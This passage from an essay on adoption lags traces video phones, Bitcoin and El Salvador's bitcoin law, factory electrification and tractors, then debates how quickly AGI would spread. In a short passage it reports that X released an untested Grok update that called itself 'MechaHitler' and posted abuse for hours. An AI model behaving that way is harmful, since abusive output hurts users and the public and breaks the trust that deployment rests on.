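Rohlfs considered two ways to reach a critical mass of subscribers. The company could give the service away for a limited time to a group large enough to keep it going, though he warned that "half measures are worse than useless". It could also start with a low price and raise it as subscribers joined. AT&T charged businesses about $160 a month when there was almost nobody to call. Rohlfs's paper appeared in the spring of 1974, when the number of sets in Pittsburgh had fallen almost to five.

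The model doesn't show whether the Picturephone was a good product that never reached critical mass or was priced too high for any number of users to sustain it. The network would shrink to zero in both cases, so the subscriber figures would look the same. Rohlfs assumed that the service could cover its costs once it was large enough, and he pointed out that a real seller has no such guarantee.

His paper also gives a reason to doubt that the shortage of people to call was the whole problem. A network of two may be enough for people who talk to each other constantly. Rohlfs thought the telephone had started largely this way, with private lines between pairs of users. A company with two busy offices could have used Picturephones like that, as Westinghouse did in its trial. Few companies did, which suggests that seeing the other person added too little to an ordinary call to justify the price.

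### After the price fell

Cheap cameras and fast internet connections removed most of the old obstacles. In 1993 a scientist at Cambridge University put a camera's pictures of a coffee pot on the web, and commercial webcams soon followed. Skype brought internet calls to home computers in the 2000s. Apple added FaceTime to the iPhone in 2010, so people who bought the phone for other reasons also got a video phone. Only 3% of American adults had high-speed internet in 2000, but 73% had it at home by 2019.

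Use grew more slowly than these figures might suggest. In 2004 the MIT Technology Review column *Can You See Me Now?* called videoconferencing "the eternal technology of tomorrow". Around 2010, more than 40 years after the video telephone first went on sale, Carey and Elton still classed it as a new medium because it had yet to establish itself. Skype claimed 300 million users in 2019, but Science News says people used it occasionally, for international or prearranged calls. The number of users (the extensive margin) had grown a great deal, but how much each person used the technology (the intensive margin) lagged behind.

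The 2010s are a better test of the explanations than the 1970s. Video calls cost next to nothing, the picture was good, and many people's friends and colleagues had the equipment, yet video did not displace the ordinary phone call. This suggests that price and the lack of people to call were not the only obstacles. By 2019 most people could make video calls but usually had no strong reason to.

Video calling grew quickly after governments ordered people to stay at home in March 2020. Zoom, whose software was already common at American universities, had at most about 10 million daily meeting participants in December 2019, 200 million in March and 300 million in April. These figures overstate the number of users, because someone who joined three meetings in a day was counted three times, but repeat counting can't explain a thirtyfold increase in four months.

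The model can reproduce a jump like this if "price" includes the trouble and embarrassment of a call as well as the money. Suppose the total is 0.36, too high for any network to survive. If a lockdown makes every call worth four times as much, the effect is the same as cutting the price to 0.09. The critical mass is then 10%, and a network that passes it grows to 90%. These numbers are invented, and the real network of 2019 was far from empty, but the example shows that use can leap when people's circumstances change, even if the technology stays the same.

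Zoom also let guests join without an account or an existing connection with the person who invited them, so one subscriber could hold a meeting with twenty people who had never signed up. As schools closed, the company gave them unlimited free meeting time, which is close to Rohlfs's suggestion of free service for a chosen group.

People still disliked being seen. Jeremy Bailenson, who runs a laboratory at Stanford University that studies virtual interaction, blamed the exhaustion people felt after video calls partly on hours of staring faces and the "all-day mirror" of their own image. He began hiding his own picture. But when the alternative was not meeting at all, people made the calls despite the discomfort that Spaulding found in the 1960s press.

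### Known for decades

The public knew about video phones long before adopting them, so ignorance caused none of the delay. AT&T invited reporters in 1927, showed the ikonophone to thousands of visitors in 1930 and put the Picturephone in a World's Fair. Millions of people who had never seen one knew the idea from *The Jetsons*, a 1960s cartoon about a family of the future. The disclosure lag was close to zero, while the adoption lag was 93 years, or 50 counted from the Pittsburgh service. AT&T had good reason to publicise its work, because a telephone company can't build a network of customers in secret. We therefore can't infer from its openness what a developer without that need would do.

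Knowing about video phones didn't help people predict when they would spread. AT&T's forecast for 1975 was about 200 times too high, while later observers underestimated the technology. Invention & Technology's *Sometimes A Dumb Notion*, written before the pandemic, called the Picturephone an elaborate solution in search of a problem and noted that face-to-face calling still had only a modest market. That was a fair conclusion from several decades of evidence, but by 2019 people already had the cameras, connections and software at home, so past slow growth was a poor guide to how fast use could rise.

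Even after decades of warning, not everyone had prepared. In April 2020 strangers were breaking into Zoom meetings so often that the practice became known as "Zoombombing". Zoom added close to 100 privacy, safety and security features by July, after many new users had already joined. Many of these fixes could come late because a hijacked meeting rarely does permanent damage.

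## Cryptocurrency: widely known and much less widely used

Video calls eventually became routine, so their slow start now looks like a delay. Cryptocurrency, digital money that works without a bank to keep the accounts, has been public since 2008 and may never become routine. Most Americans and Canadians have heard of it and a minority have owned some, but very few use it for payments, its original purpose.

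### The double-spending problem

Someone who pays with a banknote no longer has it. A digital coin is only data, so its owner could copy it and send it to two shops. This is the double-spending problem, and the usual solution is a central bookkeeper. When a customer pays by card, a bank checks the balance, deducts the money and refuses the next payment if there isn't enough left.

In 1982 the American cryptographer David Chaum proposed electronic cash that would keep payments private. A bank would sign each coin without seeing its serial number, as someone might sign a slip of paper through a carbon-lined envelope. The bank could later confirm its signature without learning which customer had withdrawn the coin. But the bank still had to check every coin against a list of those already spent, so the scheme needed a bank. Chaum's company, DigiCash, went bankrupt in 1998.

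On 31 October 2008 someone using the name Satoshi Nakamoto sent a cryptography mailing list a paper on how to do without the bank. The Bitcoin network started in January 2009. Suppose Alice has one bitcoin and wants to pay it to Bob:

1. Alice signs the payment with a secret key that only she holds and sends it to the computers on the network.
2. Computers called miners gather recent payments into a block. Each block contains a digital fingerprint of the one before, so the blocks form a chain, the blockchain, and changing an old block would break every later link.
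3. To add a block, a miner has to find a number that gives the block a fingerprint below a set value. The only method is trial and error, which takes the whole network about ten minutes. The winner earns new bitcoins and fees.
4. The other computers check the block almost instantly and reject it if it spends any coin twice. They treat the chain that took the most work as the true record.

If Alice sends the same coin to Carol, only one of the two payments can enter the chain. To cancel Bob's payment afterwards, she would have to build a rival chain and overtake the real one. If she controls a share *q* of the network's computing power, less than half, and is *z* blocks behind, the chance that she ever catches up is:

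(*q* / (1 − *q*))ᶻ

If she has 10% of the computing power and is six blocks behind, her chance of catching up is (1/9)⁶, or about 1 in 530,000. With 40% it is (2/3)⁶, or about 1 in 11, and with more than half she would eventually succeed. So instead of trusting a bank, Bob has to assume that no attacker controls most of the computing power.

Ethereum, which launched in 2015, added programs to the blockchain, such as one that releases a payment when a condition is met. Many people have used it to issue their own coins.

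Bitcoin became public soon after it was developed. Nakamoto told the mailing list that the code came before the paper, so some version of the software existed privately first, probably for months rather than years.

### Hearing of it, owning it and paying with it

The Bank of Canada, the country's central bank, began surveying Canadians about Bitcoin in 2016. Balutel, Felt and Rusu (2025), in *Canadian Bitcoin Ownership in 2023*, report that the share of Canadians who had heard of it rose from 62% in 2016 to 93% in 2023. The share who owned any rose from 3.2% in 2016 to a peak of 13.1% in 2021, when the price was high, and had fallen to 9.9% by 2023.

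People can have heard of Bitcoin without knowing much about it. The survey included three questions on whether its supply is fixed, whether a government backs it and whether a public record lists every transaction. Respondents gained a point for each right answer and lost one for each wrong answer, and 60% of non-owners and well over a third of owners scored zero or less.

About a third of the owners said they bought things with bitcoin at least once a month, or roughly 3% of Canadians. That figure overstates its use in ordinary shops, because most of them had last spent it at businesses such as cryptocurrency exchanges and casinos.

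American surveys show a similar gap. The Pew Research Center (2026) has asked adults whether they have heard of cryptocurrency and whether they have ever invested in, traded or used it. The Federal Reserve's *Economic Well-Being of U.S. Households in 2025* (2026) covers what people did with it in each year. The first two columns of figures below are from Pew and the last two are from the Federal Reserve.

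| Year | Have heard of it | Have ever invested in, traded or used it | Bought or held it as an investment that year | Bought something or paid with it that year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 86% | 16% | 11% | 2% |
| 2022 | 88% | 16% | 8% | 2% |
| 2023 | 88% | 17% | 7% | 1% |
| 2024 | 86% | 17% | 7% | 2% |
| 2025 | – | – | 9% | 2% |
| 2026 (January) | 86% | 19% | – | – |

*About 1 in 5 Americans have used crypto* (Faverio, 2026) describes use as "fairly stable". The figure for people who have ever used crypto includes those who have since sold everything, so it can rise while the number of current owners falls. That happened between 2021 and 2023, when the share of investors dropped from 11% to 7%.

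Paying with cryptocurrency was rare throughout. The Federal Reserve also cites a 2024 study of how Americans pay, in which 0.3% of adults had paid with cryptocurrency in the past month and 83% had paid with cash.

Some people who paid with cryptocurrency did so mainly because the recipient preferred it. Fumiko Hayashi and Aditi Routh of the Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City found that the share of these payers giving that reason rose from about 20% in 2022 to over 35% in 2024, and concluded that use had become more passive. The share fell to 26% in 2025, so the rise may have been partly noise in a small sample, as only about one respondent in fifty pays with cryptocurrency.

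### El Salvador's experiment

People might avoid paying with bitcoin because transactions cost too much, or because few shops accept it. El Salvador tried to remove both obstacles. On 7 September 2021 it became the first country to make bitcoin legal tender, alongside the US dollar. The law required every business to accept bitcoin. The government also released Chivo, an app for paying in either currency without fees, and gave $30 in bitcoin, about 0.7% of average annual income, to citizens who installed it. Drivers who paid with Chivo got cheaper petrol.

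The government published little about the results, so for *Are Cryptocurrencies Currencies?* Alvarez, Argente and Van Patten (2022) collected their own data. In February 2022, five months after the launch, interviewers surveyed 1,800 households across the country in person, because a phone or online survey would have missed many of the people least able to use the app. The researchers also traced Chivo's bitcoin transactions on the public blockchain.

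The study found that 68% of adults knew about Chivo and just over half had tried to install it, but only 20% kept using it after spending the bonus. The app also handled dollars, and fewer than 10% still used it for bitcoin. About 40% of the downloads came in the first month and almost none in 2022. Even among people who kept using the app, the typical user made no bitcoin payments in a month.

Although the law required businesses to accept bitcoin, only 20% did. Bitcoin accounted for about 5% of sales, and 88% of the businesses that accepted it converted what they received into dollars.

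President Nayib Bukele had said that the law would help the 70% of Salvadorans who did not use banks, according to Black Belt News Network. But people who already had a bank account were more likely to install the Chivo app and to keep using it, as were the young and the educated. The app also did little for families who depend on money from relatives abroad, since only 3% of adults had received any in bitcoin through it.

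People who knew about Chivo but hadn't tried it most often said they preferred cash. The next most common reason was distrust of the system or of bitcoin. When interviewers asked why they didn't use bitcoin itself, more than half said the main reason was that they didn't understand or trust it, while fewer than 10% said it was the unstable price. Alvarez and colleagues suggest that privacy concerns explain much of this, because Chivo users had to identify themselves and cash users don't. That is possible, but people can also prefer cash out of habit or because it always works.

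Other people's choices mattered too, as the critical-mass model of video phones predicts. Someone whose close friends and relatives had all downloaded Chivo was about 25 percentage points more likely to try it than someone whose friends and relatives had not. Part of this gap may reflect friends' similarity to each other rather than their influence, although leaving age, education and similar traits out of the calculation barely changed the result.

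The experiment removed fees as an obstacle but only partly solved the problem of acceptance, since four out of five businesses still didn't take bitcoin. Salvadorans were judging a government app as well as the currency. The study is therefore strong evidence that a legal mandate and a cash bonus can't create a habit of using bitcoin within five months, but weaker evidence that Salvadorans would reject bitcoin in any form.

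The law has since lost most of its force. In December 2024 the government agreed to a $1.4 billion loan from the International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to countries in financial difficulty. According to Black Belt News Network, the conditions were that businesses could refuse bitcoin, people would pay taxes only in dollars, and the state would gradually withdraw from Chivo. Parliament passed the reform on 29 January 2025 by 55 votes to 2.

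Accounts differ on whether bitcoin is still legal tender in El Salvador. CryptoNewz's *El Salvador Congress Amends Bitcoin Laws to Meet IMF Agreement* quotes a ruling-party lawmaker who said the reform ensured its "permanence as legal tender". BeInCrypto reports that lawmakers deleted the references to legal tender, and the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, also considers bitcoin no longer legal tender. The label makes little practical difference if shops don't have to accept bitcoin and people can't pay taxes with it.

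In December 2025 the IMF (2025) described talks on the sale of Chivo as "well advanced". According to The Block's *El Salvador has not used public funds to accumulate bitcoin* (2026), the IMF has since found that El Salvador's government spent no public money to accumulate bitcoin after June 2025, and that private donations explain the documented additions to its holdings.

### Delayed or declined

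Low use of a technology can mean that people haven't got round to it yet (delayed adoption) or that they have considered it and prefer what they already have (declined adoption). Early on, the two look the same, as adoption curves for corn can before they level off at different ceilings.

The share of Americans who paid with cryptocurrency was 2% in 2021 and still 2% in 2025. If it had been following an S-curve that would eventually reach everyone, even one as slow as Alabama's for hybrid corn, it would have grown to about 14% by then. So payment with cryptocurrency is probably not in the early part of an ordinary S-curve, though growth could still start later.

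Balutel and colleagues report that, among Canadians who had never owned bitcoin, the share who said this was mainly because they didn't understand it or found it hard to use fell from 39% in 2021 to 32% in 2023. The share who mainly distrusted private digital currencies rose from 27% to 34%. People who don't understand bitcoin may adopt it once they do, but those who distrust it have already formed an opinion. These answers are about owning bitcoin, though, and people could have other reasons for not paying with it.

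Canadians are evidently willing to change how they pay. The *2025 Methods-of-Payment Survey Report* (Felt, Pacouloute and Welte, 2026) found that 41% of Canadians had paid with a mobile device in the past year. Just over half had used Interac e-Transfer, which sends money to an email address or phone number. Use of every alternative to cash and cards in the survey except cryptocurrency grew moderately between 2024 and 2025.

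In El Salvador, many people tried a bitcoin app and then stopped using it. More than 60% of early downloaders made no transaction after spending their bonus, according to *El Salvador's Experiment with Bitcoin as Legal Tender* (2022), a National Bureau of Economic Research summary of the study. Since they had already used the app, ignorance of it can't explain why they stopped.

On balance, people in these three countries seem to have decided against using bitcoin for everyday payments. That decision depends on the available alternatives and could change if they do, as it did for video calls in 2020.

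### Funds and stablecoins

People have been more willing to hold cryptocurrency as an investment than to pay with it. Of the Canadian owners surveyed in 2023, 44% held bitcoin mainly as an investment, and only 11% held it mainly to buy things or send money abroad. Investors can now also buy exchange-listed funds that hold bitcoin, instead of handling the coins themselves. Canada has had these funds since 2021, and American regulators approved similar ones in January 2024.

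The Ontario Securities Commission, the province's financial regulator, has tracked ownership of cryptocurrency and these funds together. In its first survey, 13% of Canadians owned one or the other, according to its *OSC survey explores Canadians crypto ownership and knowledge*. Osler's *OSC releases crypto asset survey results* (2026) reports that the share was 10% in 2023 and 25% in the latest survey, which ran from late 2025 into early 2026. The most common reasons for buying included diversifying a portfolio and speculating.

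A jump from 10% to 25% in about two years deserves some caution. The central bank's survey also found about 10% in 2023, so the two Canadian surveys had similar results before the jump. But in the United States, the share of people using cryptocurrency for any purpose rose only from 8% in 2024 to 10% in 2025. Even the head of the Canadian branch of Coinbase, a large trading platform, called the result surprising in MoneySense's *One in four Canadians own crypto, says OSC survey*. The 25% may not last, because Bitcoin's price fell by more than a quarter after the survey, and ownership in Canada dropped when the price fell in 2022.

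Stablecoins are cryptocurrencies whose issuers try to keep each coin at a fixed value, usually one US dollar. They avoid the price swings that make bitcoin awkward for payments. In 2025 the US Congress set rules for issuing them in the GENIUS Act. In the latest Ontario survey, 11% of Canadians had held or used a stablecoin. Their main use was to trade for other cryptocurrencies. Osler also reports that 20% used them for international payments, up from 14% in 2023. The 20% must be a share of stablecoin users rather than of all Canadians, which would make it about 2% of the population.

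Both products bring back the kind of middleman that Nakamoto's design removed. Investors in a bitcoin fund rely on its manager to look after the coins, and stablecoin holders rely on the issuer to keep enough money in reserve. Among Canadians who bought cryptocurrency directly, almost half left it with the platform that sold it to them. Cryptocurrency has spread mostly as a financial asset, so the length of its adoption lag depends on which use one counts. It reached perhaps a tenth to a quarter of Canadians as an investment within 17 years, but it has hardly begun to spread as everyday money.

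### What this means for AGI

A few people saw Bitcoin's potential almost at once. In January 2009 Hal Finney, the programmer who received the first bitcoin payment, imagined it becoming the world's main payment system and calculated that each coin would then be worth about $10 million. Nearly eight years later, 38% of Canadians had not heard of it. Only about 8% of the Canadians who owned bitcoin in 2023 got their first bitcoin before 2016, though that figure leaves out early buyers who had sold everything.

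The disclosure lag for AGI could likewise end once a small group of specialists knew about it, years before most officials or voters paid attention. The adjustment period would have begun, but few people would be using it to prepare. Even those few might not know what to prepare for. Finney was right that bitcoin could become valuable, but it did so without becoming the world's main payment system.

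Bitcoin, like the video phone, became famous without becoming part of daily life. This is some reason to expect AGI to spread slowly, but people could ignore bitcoin without losing much because they already had cards and bank transfers that worked. A company would find it harder to ignore AGI if its competitors were using it to do the same work for less money.

A technology can have large effects even when few people use it. Only 2% of American adults used cryptocurrency to buy something or make a payment in 2025, yet 9% of the victims of fraud other than credit card fraud said it was involved. Among victims who lost money, the median loss after any recovery was $900 when cryptocurrency was involved and $30 overall, according to the Federal Reserve. El Salvador's government held about 15% of its foreign reserves in bitcoin in 2025, which exposed taxpayers to risk even if they had never installed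 Chivo. The Council on Foreign Relations argues that such holdings contributed to the country's debt crisis in 2022.

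## Why use trails capability, and whether AGI would remove the causes

Video phones and bitcoin spread slowly partly because people could do without them. Factory owners had much more to gain from electric motors, yet they took decades to adopt them. Motors first drove factory machinery in about 1883. In 1899 they made up less than 5% of the power capacity driving machines in American manufacturing, and by 1919 they had passed 50%.

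The economist Paul David made this delay famous in his 1990 paper *The Dynamo and the Computer*. Three years earlier, the Nobel laureate Robert Solow had remarked that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. David answered that computers had spread about as far by the late 1980s as electric motors had by 1900, so it was too early to be disappointed. He later defended and qualified the comparison in *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth* (David 2000).

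### Motors on old shafts

A steam-powered factory usually had one engine, which turned iron or steel shafts that hung from the ceiling and ran the length of each floor (Devine 1983, *From Shafts to Wires*). Leather belts carried the motion from the shafts to the machines, so the machines had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts. The whole system ran all day, even when few machines were in use. If a shaft broke, everyone in the room stopped work until someone fixed it.

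The first electric factories kept all of this and changed only what turned the shafts. At a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, power came by overhead wire from a dam upriver, and a single motor drove 1,200 looms through the old shafts. Such a limited change was easy to make, but owners gained little beyond a more convenient source of power.

In the 1890s manufacturers began to divide the shafting into shorter sections, each with its own motor and group of machines. General Electric's works in Schenectady, New York, had 43 motors turning about a mile of shafting. With this "group drive", managers could shut down one department while the others ran, and a factory typically burned 20 to 25% less coal. But fuel was only 0.5 to 3% of the cost of making a product, so even a 25% saving came to less than 1% of that cost.

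### A motor for each machine

The large gains came when owners gave every machine its own motor, an arrangement called unit drive, and removed the shafts. They could then arrange machines in the order of the work. Overhead cranes could reach any part of the floor, roofs no longer had to carry heavy shafting, and a fault stopped one machine instead of a roomful. F. B. Crocker, a Columbia professor, reported in 1901 that factories often made 20 or 30% more with the same space, machinery and workers. His figures came from manufacturers describing their own successes, so the average gain was probably smaller.

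Engineers therefore knew about the benefits by 1901, but unit drive became the most common arrangement only in the 1920s. Devine traces part of the delay to the machines, which toolmakers had always built with pulleys for belts. In 1904, several of the largest lathe makers had adapted only 30% of their models to take a motor. Unit drive also needed five to seven times as much motor capacity as group drive, because each motor had to handle its own machine's heaviest load, while a shared motor only had to handle the average.

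Cheap electricity also arrived late. In 1909 manufacturers generated the power for 64% of their motor capacity, but by 1919 utilities supplied 57% of it. Utilities' charges fell substantially in real terms between 1914 and 1917, according to David and Wright's *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (1999).

David and Wright blame most of the slow progress before the 1920s on old factories that still worked. Suppose an old factory makes a product for $90 in running costs. A new electric factory could make it for $70, plus $25 to cover construction. That totals $95, so the owner of the old factory does better to keep it. But a company that needs a new factory anyway would pay $115 with the old kind ($90 plus $25), so it chooses the electric one. This is why utilities found it easier to sell power to companies that were building new plants. One shoe factory in Maine kept its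 line shafts until 1962.

The table shows how power and productivity changed in American manufacturing. The figures are Devine's, with both productivity measures reset to 100 in 1899.

| Year | Electric share of power driving machines | Output per hour worked | Output per unit of capital |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1899 | under 5% | 100 | 100 |
| 1909 | 25% | 114 | 85 |
| 1919 | 53% | 128 | 70 |
| 1929 | 78% | 220 | 107 |

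Output per hour rose by 12% between 1909 and 1919 and by 72% in the following decade. Output per unit of capital fell until 1919, partly because many factories had added motors to their existing equipment, and then recovered.

Electricity was not the only cause of the 1920s rise in productivity. David and Wright also point to the end of mass immigration from Europe, which World War I interrupted and Congress then restricted. Industrial workers' hourly pay, relative to prices, was 50 to 70% higher after 1920 than a decade earlier. Employers became choosier about whom they hired, and workers stayed longer in their jobs.

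Some of the delay in the productivity figures is simple arithmetic. David points out that a cost-saving technology adds most to productivity growth after it has passed 50% adoption. Suppose adopters' costs are lower by a fraction *g*, and the share of adopters, *s*, follows the S-shaped curve that Griliches fitted to hybrid corn, with a ceiling of 100%. If average cost starts at 1, it is 1 − *gs* once a share *s* has adopted, and it falls each year by this proportion:

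*bgs*(1 − *s*) / (1 − *gs*)

With *b* = 0.12, roughly the speed at which motors spread after 1909, and an invented cost saving of 20%, this comes to about 0.1% a year when adoption is at 5% and almost 0.7% when it is at 53%. So a useful technology can have almost no visible effect on the statistics in its first decades. David and Wright report that manufacturing output, measured relative to labour and capital together, grew by more than 5% a year in the 1920s. That is far above 0.7%, so savings of this size couldn't have produced the boom alone.

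David writes that there is "nothing foreordained" about how a general-purpose technology spreads, because its path depends on decisions that companies and governments have yet to make. He therefore doesn't assume that computers will spread on the same schedule as electricity.

### Tractors and the causes of delay

Farm tractors spread slowly for a partly different reason. The economist Daniel Gross distinguishes between how many users a technology has and how many uses it has. He finds that farmers adopted tractors quickly for the few jobs that early models suited, and more widely only once manufacturers had made them versatile. In *The Diffusion of the Tractor in American Agriculture*, Olmstead and Rhode attribute the long period when farms kept both horses and tractors largely to the technical limits of the early machines. So, as with hybrid corn in Alabama, adoption looked slow partly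 because the technology was still being developed.

These histories suggest several causes of delay, and fields such as medicine, where mistakes cost more, add to them:

- Early versions can't do the whole job, like the first tractors.
- Users need complementary equipment. Motors needed redesigned machine tools and cheap power.
- Organisations have to change how they work, as factories did when they rearranged their machines.
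- People lack the skills. In 1905 the Detroit Edison Company offered to lend manufacturers motors and to provide the engineering and installation free.
- Old equipment still works, so replacing it early wastes money.
- Buyers want proof that the technology is reliable. In 1926 a General Electric engineer still thought it hard to choose between group and unit drive without knowing all of a factory's operating conditions.
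- Regulators have to approve some uses, and somebody has to answer for any harm. Liability can also speed adoption, and many manufacturers paid less for fire insurance after they installed group drive.

### Speed limits for AI

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to run into most of these obstacles. Their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* argues that speed limits apply to inventing AI methods, turning them into products and getting people to use them.

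Invention slows when researchers concentrate on the same ideas. Narayanan and Kapoor note that the number of AI papers has been doubling in under two years, but that the field neglected neural networks, the basis of today's systems, for decades.

Products take time because developers have to learn from real use. AlphaZero, a program that plays chess and other board games, became better than any human within hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars improved in a similar loop, as better software let them drive in more realistic conditions and so collect better data. But this took more than two decades because a mistake on the road can kill someone, so developers could expand their trials only gradually. Narayanan and Kapoor think the same limit applies to drug testing and economic policy, where AI would have to experiment on people to learn anything new.

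They expect adoption to be slowest in work where errors are dangerous. They looked at about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting whether a defendant will reoffend, and found that most relied on simple statistical methods that were decades old. More complex models are harder to check in advance. They give the example of a tool made by the software company Epic to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It did well in the company's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. Regulation, such as the approval process for medical devices in the United States and the European Union's strict requirements for high-risk AI, adds to the delay.

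Narayanan and Kapoor say their argument would hold "even if progress in AI methods can be arbitrarily sped up", because they think AI's benefits and risks come mainly from its deployment.

Radiology seems to support them. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that people should stop training radiologists because AI would soon outperform them. The Mayo Clinic, a leading American hospital, now uses more than 250 AI models, mostly in radiology, and employs 55% more radiologists than in 2016, according to Prospect. But this is weak evidence about AGI. A model that reads one kind of scan does only part of a radiologist's job, so the hospital may have kept hiring because the software was too limited, even if it adopted each model promptly.

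### The reply from the AI Futures Project

In 2025 the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts the development of advanced AI, replied to Narayanan and Kapoor in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. The reply argues that they studied the most cautious users of AI, whereas the boldest will set the pace. That year the social network X released an untested update to its chatbot, Grok. The chatbot then called itself "MechaHitler" and posted abuse for hours. X took it down only briefly, and millions of people kept asking it questions.

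The group also argues that general-purpose chatbots have let staff bypass the institutions that used to decide what they could use. A hospital that wanted a sepsis predictor had to hold meetings, pay a supplier, connect the software to its records and train its doctors, whereas a doctor can get a second opinion by typing a treatment plan into ChatGPT. AI Futures Project cites a study in which 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and a doctor who co-wrote the reply thinks the figure is about right.

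For self-driving cars, the reply is that teenagers learn to drive in a few months, and some are passable after ten or twenty hours. It is therefore possible to learn much faster than the cars did, and the limit was how much data their software needed. This is a good argument against treating two decades as a fixed delay. But teenagers must still pass a test, and they usually pay more for insurance until they have a safe record. Software that learned faster would also have to show that it could drive safely.

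The example of doctors shows that people can easily use AI even when their institution is slow to adopt it, but not that the institution has handed over any decisions. A doctor who asks a chatbot to look for mistakes still chooses the treatment and is responsible for it. AI Futures Project agrees that there are still no good AI tools for predicting sepsis. Doctors have been quick to adopt AI as an adviser but slow to let it replace their own judgement, so each side can cite them as evidence.

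Cautious hospitals help determine when AI reaches general use (*L* in the earlier notation), but the boldest users may determine when its effects become irreversible (*E*). AI Futures Project expects the most important adopters to be AI developers, governments and armed forces, and none of them has to wait for hospitals to adopt AI first. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, another reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, accepts that the effects may be gradual at first but denies that this makes AI like earlier technologies.

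### Is slow diffusion an excuse?

In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel (2025) calls blaming slow diffusion "cope", a way to avoid admitting what AI can't do. He thinks companies outside software had got little value from AI because the models of the time lacked the necessary abilities, above all the ability to learn on the job.

Patel describes a dinner at which a biologist said her work included deciding whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage, a kind of immune cell, or only looked like one. An AI researcher replied that they could easily train a model for that. Patel thinks the reply missed the point, because another laboratory prepares its slides differently and next week the biologist will have some other small task. Employers value people for their ability to pick up such things from experience and a few words of explanation, without a new training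 programme for each one. Commercial tests of AI may hide this weakness. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* notes that the tasks easiest to measure with benchmarks tend to be the least like the complex work of a profession.

Patel argues that AI able to learn as people do would spread very quickly. It could read all of a company's messages and files in minutes and take on the skills of the copies already working there. Companies hire people all the time, even though they struggle to tell good candidates from bad ones and a bad choice is expensive. Hiring AGI would be easier, because they could order another copy of a model that had already done the job well. Patel quotes the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes, who points out that skilled immigrants join the economy at once and that AGI could do so in the same way.

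The history of the tractor supports Patel's argument. A technology that can do only part of a job will spread slowly even when people are willing to use it, and better versions can remove that cause of delay. If the main obstacle to adopting AI is that current models can't learn a job, we can't infer much from their adoption about how quickly AGI would spread.

Patel's evidence from revenue is less convincing. He reasons that knowledge workers earn tens of trillions of dollars a year and that AI companies earned only a tiny fraction of that in 2025, so the models must have been far less capable than the workers. But this follows only if customers quickly buy any capable technology, which is the point in dispute. In 1901 someone could have used the same reasoning to conclude that unit drive didn't work, even though manufacturers who had tried it were reporting large gains.

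The comparison with immigrants also leaves out the laws and organisations that govern their work. Even a skilled foreign doctor may need a visa and a local licence before treating anyone. Once hired, the doctor fits into arrangements designed for human workers. An employer can discipline the doctor, a patient can sue and a court can take away the licence. An AGI could be capable of the same work before any of these arrangements existed for it.

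Most office jobs don't require a licence, though, and for those the comparison with hiring is strong. Putting an AGI into an existing job is like putting a motor at the end of an old shaft, since the organisation around it can stay the same. The motor saved factories little because fuel was at most 3% of their costs, but salaries are a much larger share of costs in most offices. If salaries are 40% of a company's costs and AGI does the same work for half the price, the company saves 20% without reorganising. Companies might save even more by redesigning themselves around AGI, but they would have a strong reason to adopt it before working out how to do that.

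Others think institutions would slow AGI down however capable it was. Narayanan titles one of his slides "Adoption happens at human speed" and cites an August 2024 survey in which 40% of American adults were using generative AI, but in only 0.5 to 3.5% of working hours. In the terms used for bank cards, adoption was much further along on the extensive margin (how many people use it) than on the intensive margin (how much they use it). A review in Jotwell, an online journal of legal scholarship, adds that buying more chips can't speed up such social changes. In *AI as Social Technology*, Farrell and Shalizi (2026) criticise writers who treat AGI as a solvent that will dissolve human institutions and leave only progress behind.

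This view is right about decisions that only people can make. But the slide's figures count the hours in which people use AI, and those can rise only as fast as people change their habits. An AGI that did whole jobs by itself would take few of its employer's working hours. People would slow it down mainly when it needed their approval or cooperation, and how often that happens varies greatly by type of work.

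### What AGI could speed up

Suppose a hospital needs ten months to connect a new system to its records and train its staff, and another 14 months for trials and approvals. An AGI that did the technical work and training a hundred times faster would cut the total from 24 months to just over 14. If an online shop needed the same ten months of work but only one month for its managers to decide, its total would fall from 11 months to just over one. The numbers are invented, but they show why the same AGI could speed up adoption much more in one organisation than in another.

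AGI would reduce shortages of skill more than it would reduce the other causes. Detroit Edison had to send engineers to its customers, and it had a limited number of them. An AGI would come with expertise, and once one copy had learned how to work in an accountancy firm, the developer could pass that knowledge on to other copies. Clients might forbid this where it would reveal their secrets to competitors, but much of the knowledge would be general. Staff would still have to learn which tasks to hand over and how to check the results.

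An AGI could also supply most of the complementary software. Toolmakers had to redesign lathes before they worked well with motors, but an AGI that matched skilled people could use programs designed for people and write whatever else it needed. People would still have to decide which accounts it could open and which payments it could make, and a careful bank might spend longer on those decisions than on installing the system.

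Companies might reorganise somewhat faster. An AGI could draft a new structure for a company in an afternoon, but the managers would have to agree to it, including those who would lose their departments. They might want to try it in one branch and wait a few months to see how customers reacted. A new company could build itself around AGI from the start without having to persuade existing managers, just as new factories were the easiest to design around electric motors.

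Existing investments would protect jobs less than they protected steam engines. The owner in the earlier example kept a factory that cost $90 per product to run because he had already paid for the building. An employee's cost is almost all running cost, because the employer has to keep paying the salary. If AGI did the work for less, the employer could save money as soon as notice periods and redundancy pay allowed. Jobs operating expensive machinery that only people can use would be an exception, at least until robots could use it.

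### What would stay slow

Proof of reliability would come quickly in some jobs and slowly in others. Suppose a customer wants to be 95% sure that an AGI makes a serious mistake in fewer than one case in 10,000. It would have to complete about 30,000 cases without one, because an AGI with exactly that error rate would have only a 5% chance of getting through so many:

(1 − 1/10,000)³⁰'⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05

Many copies of an AGI could prepare 30,000 tax returns in a day, and the customer would need only the time to check them. But if the AGI chooses cancer treatments and the test is whether patients survive five years, the trial will last at least five years however many copies take part. The AGI might find earlier signs of success, but doctors would need a reason to rely on them. A developer that replaced its model every few months would also have to show that the old results applied to the new version.

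Even good results might not persuade everyone to use AGI. Many Salvadorans kept using cash after trying a free payment app, and patients could likewise prefer a human doctor with a worse record than AGI. Trust would probably grow as people saw friends use AGI without trouble, but it would still take years to see long-term results.

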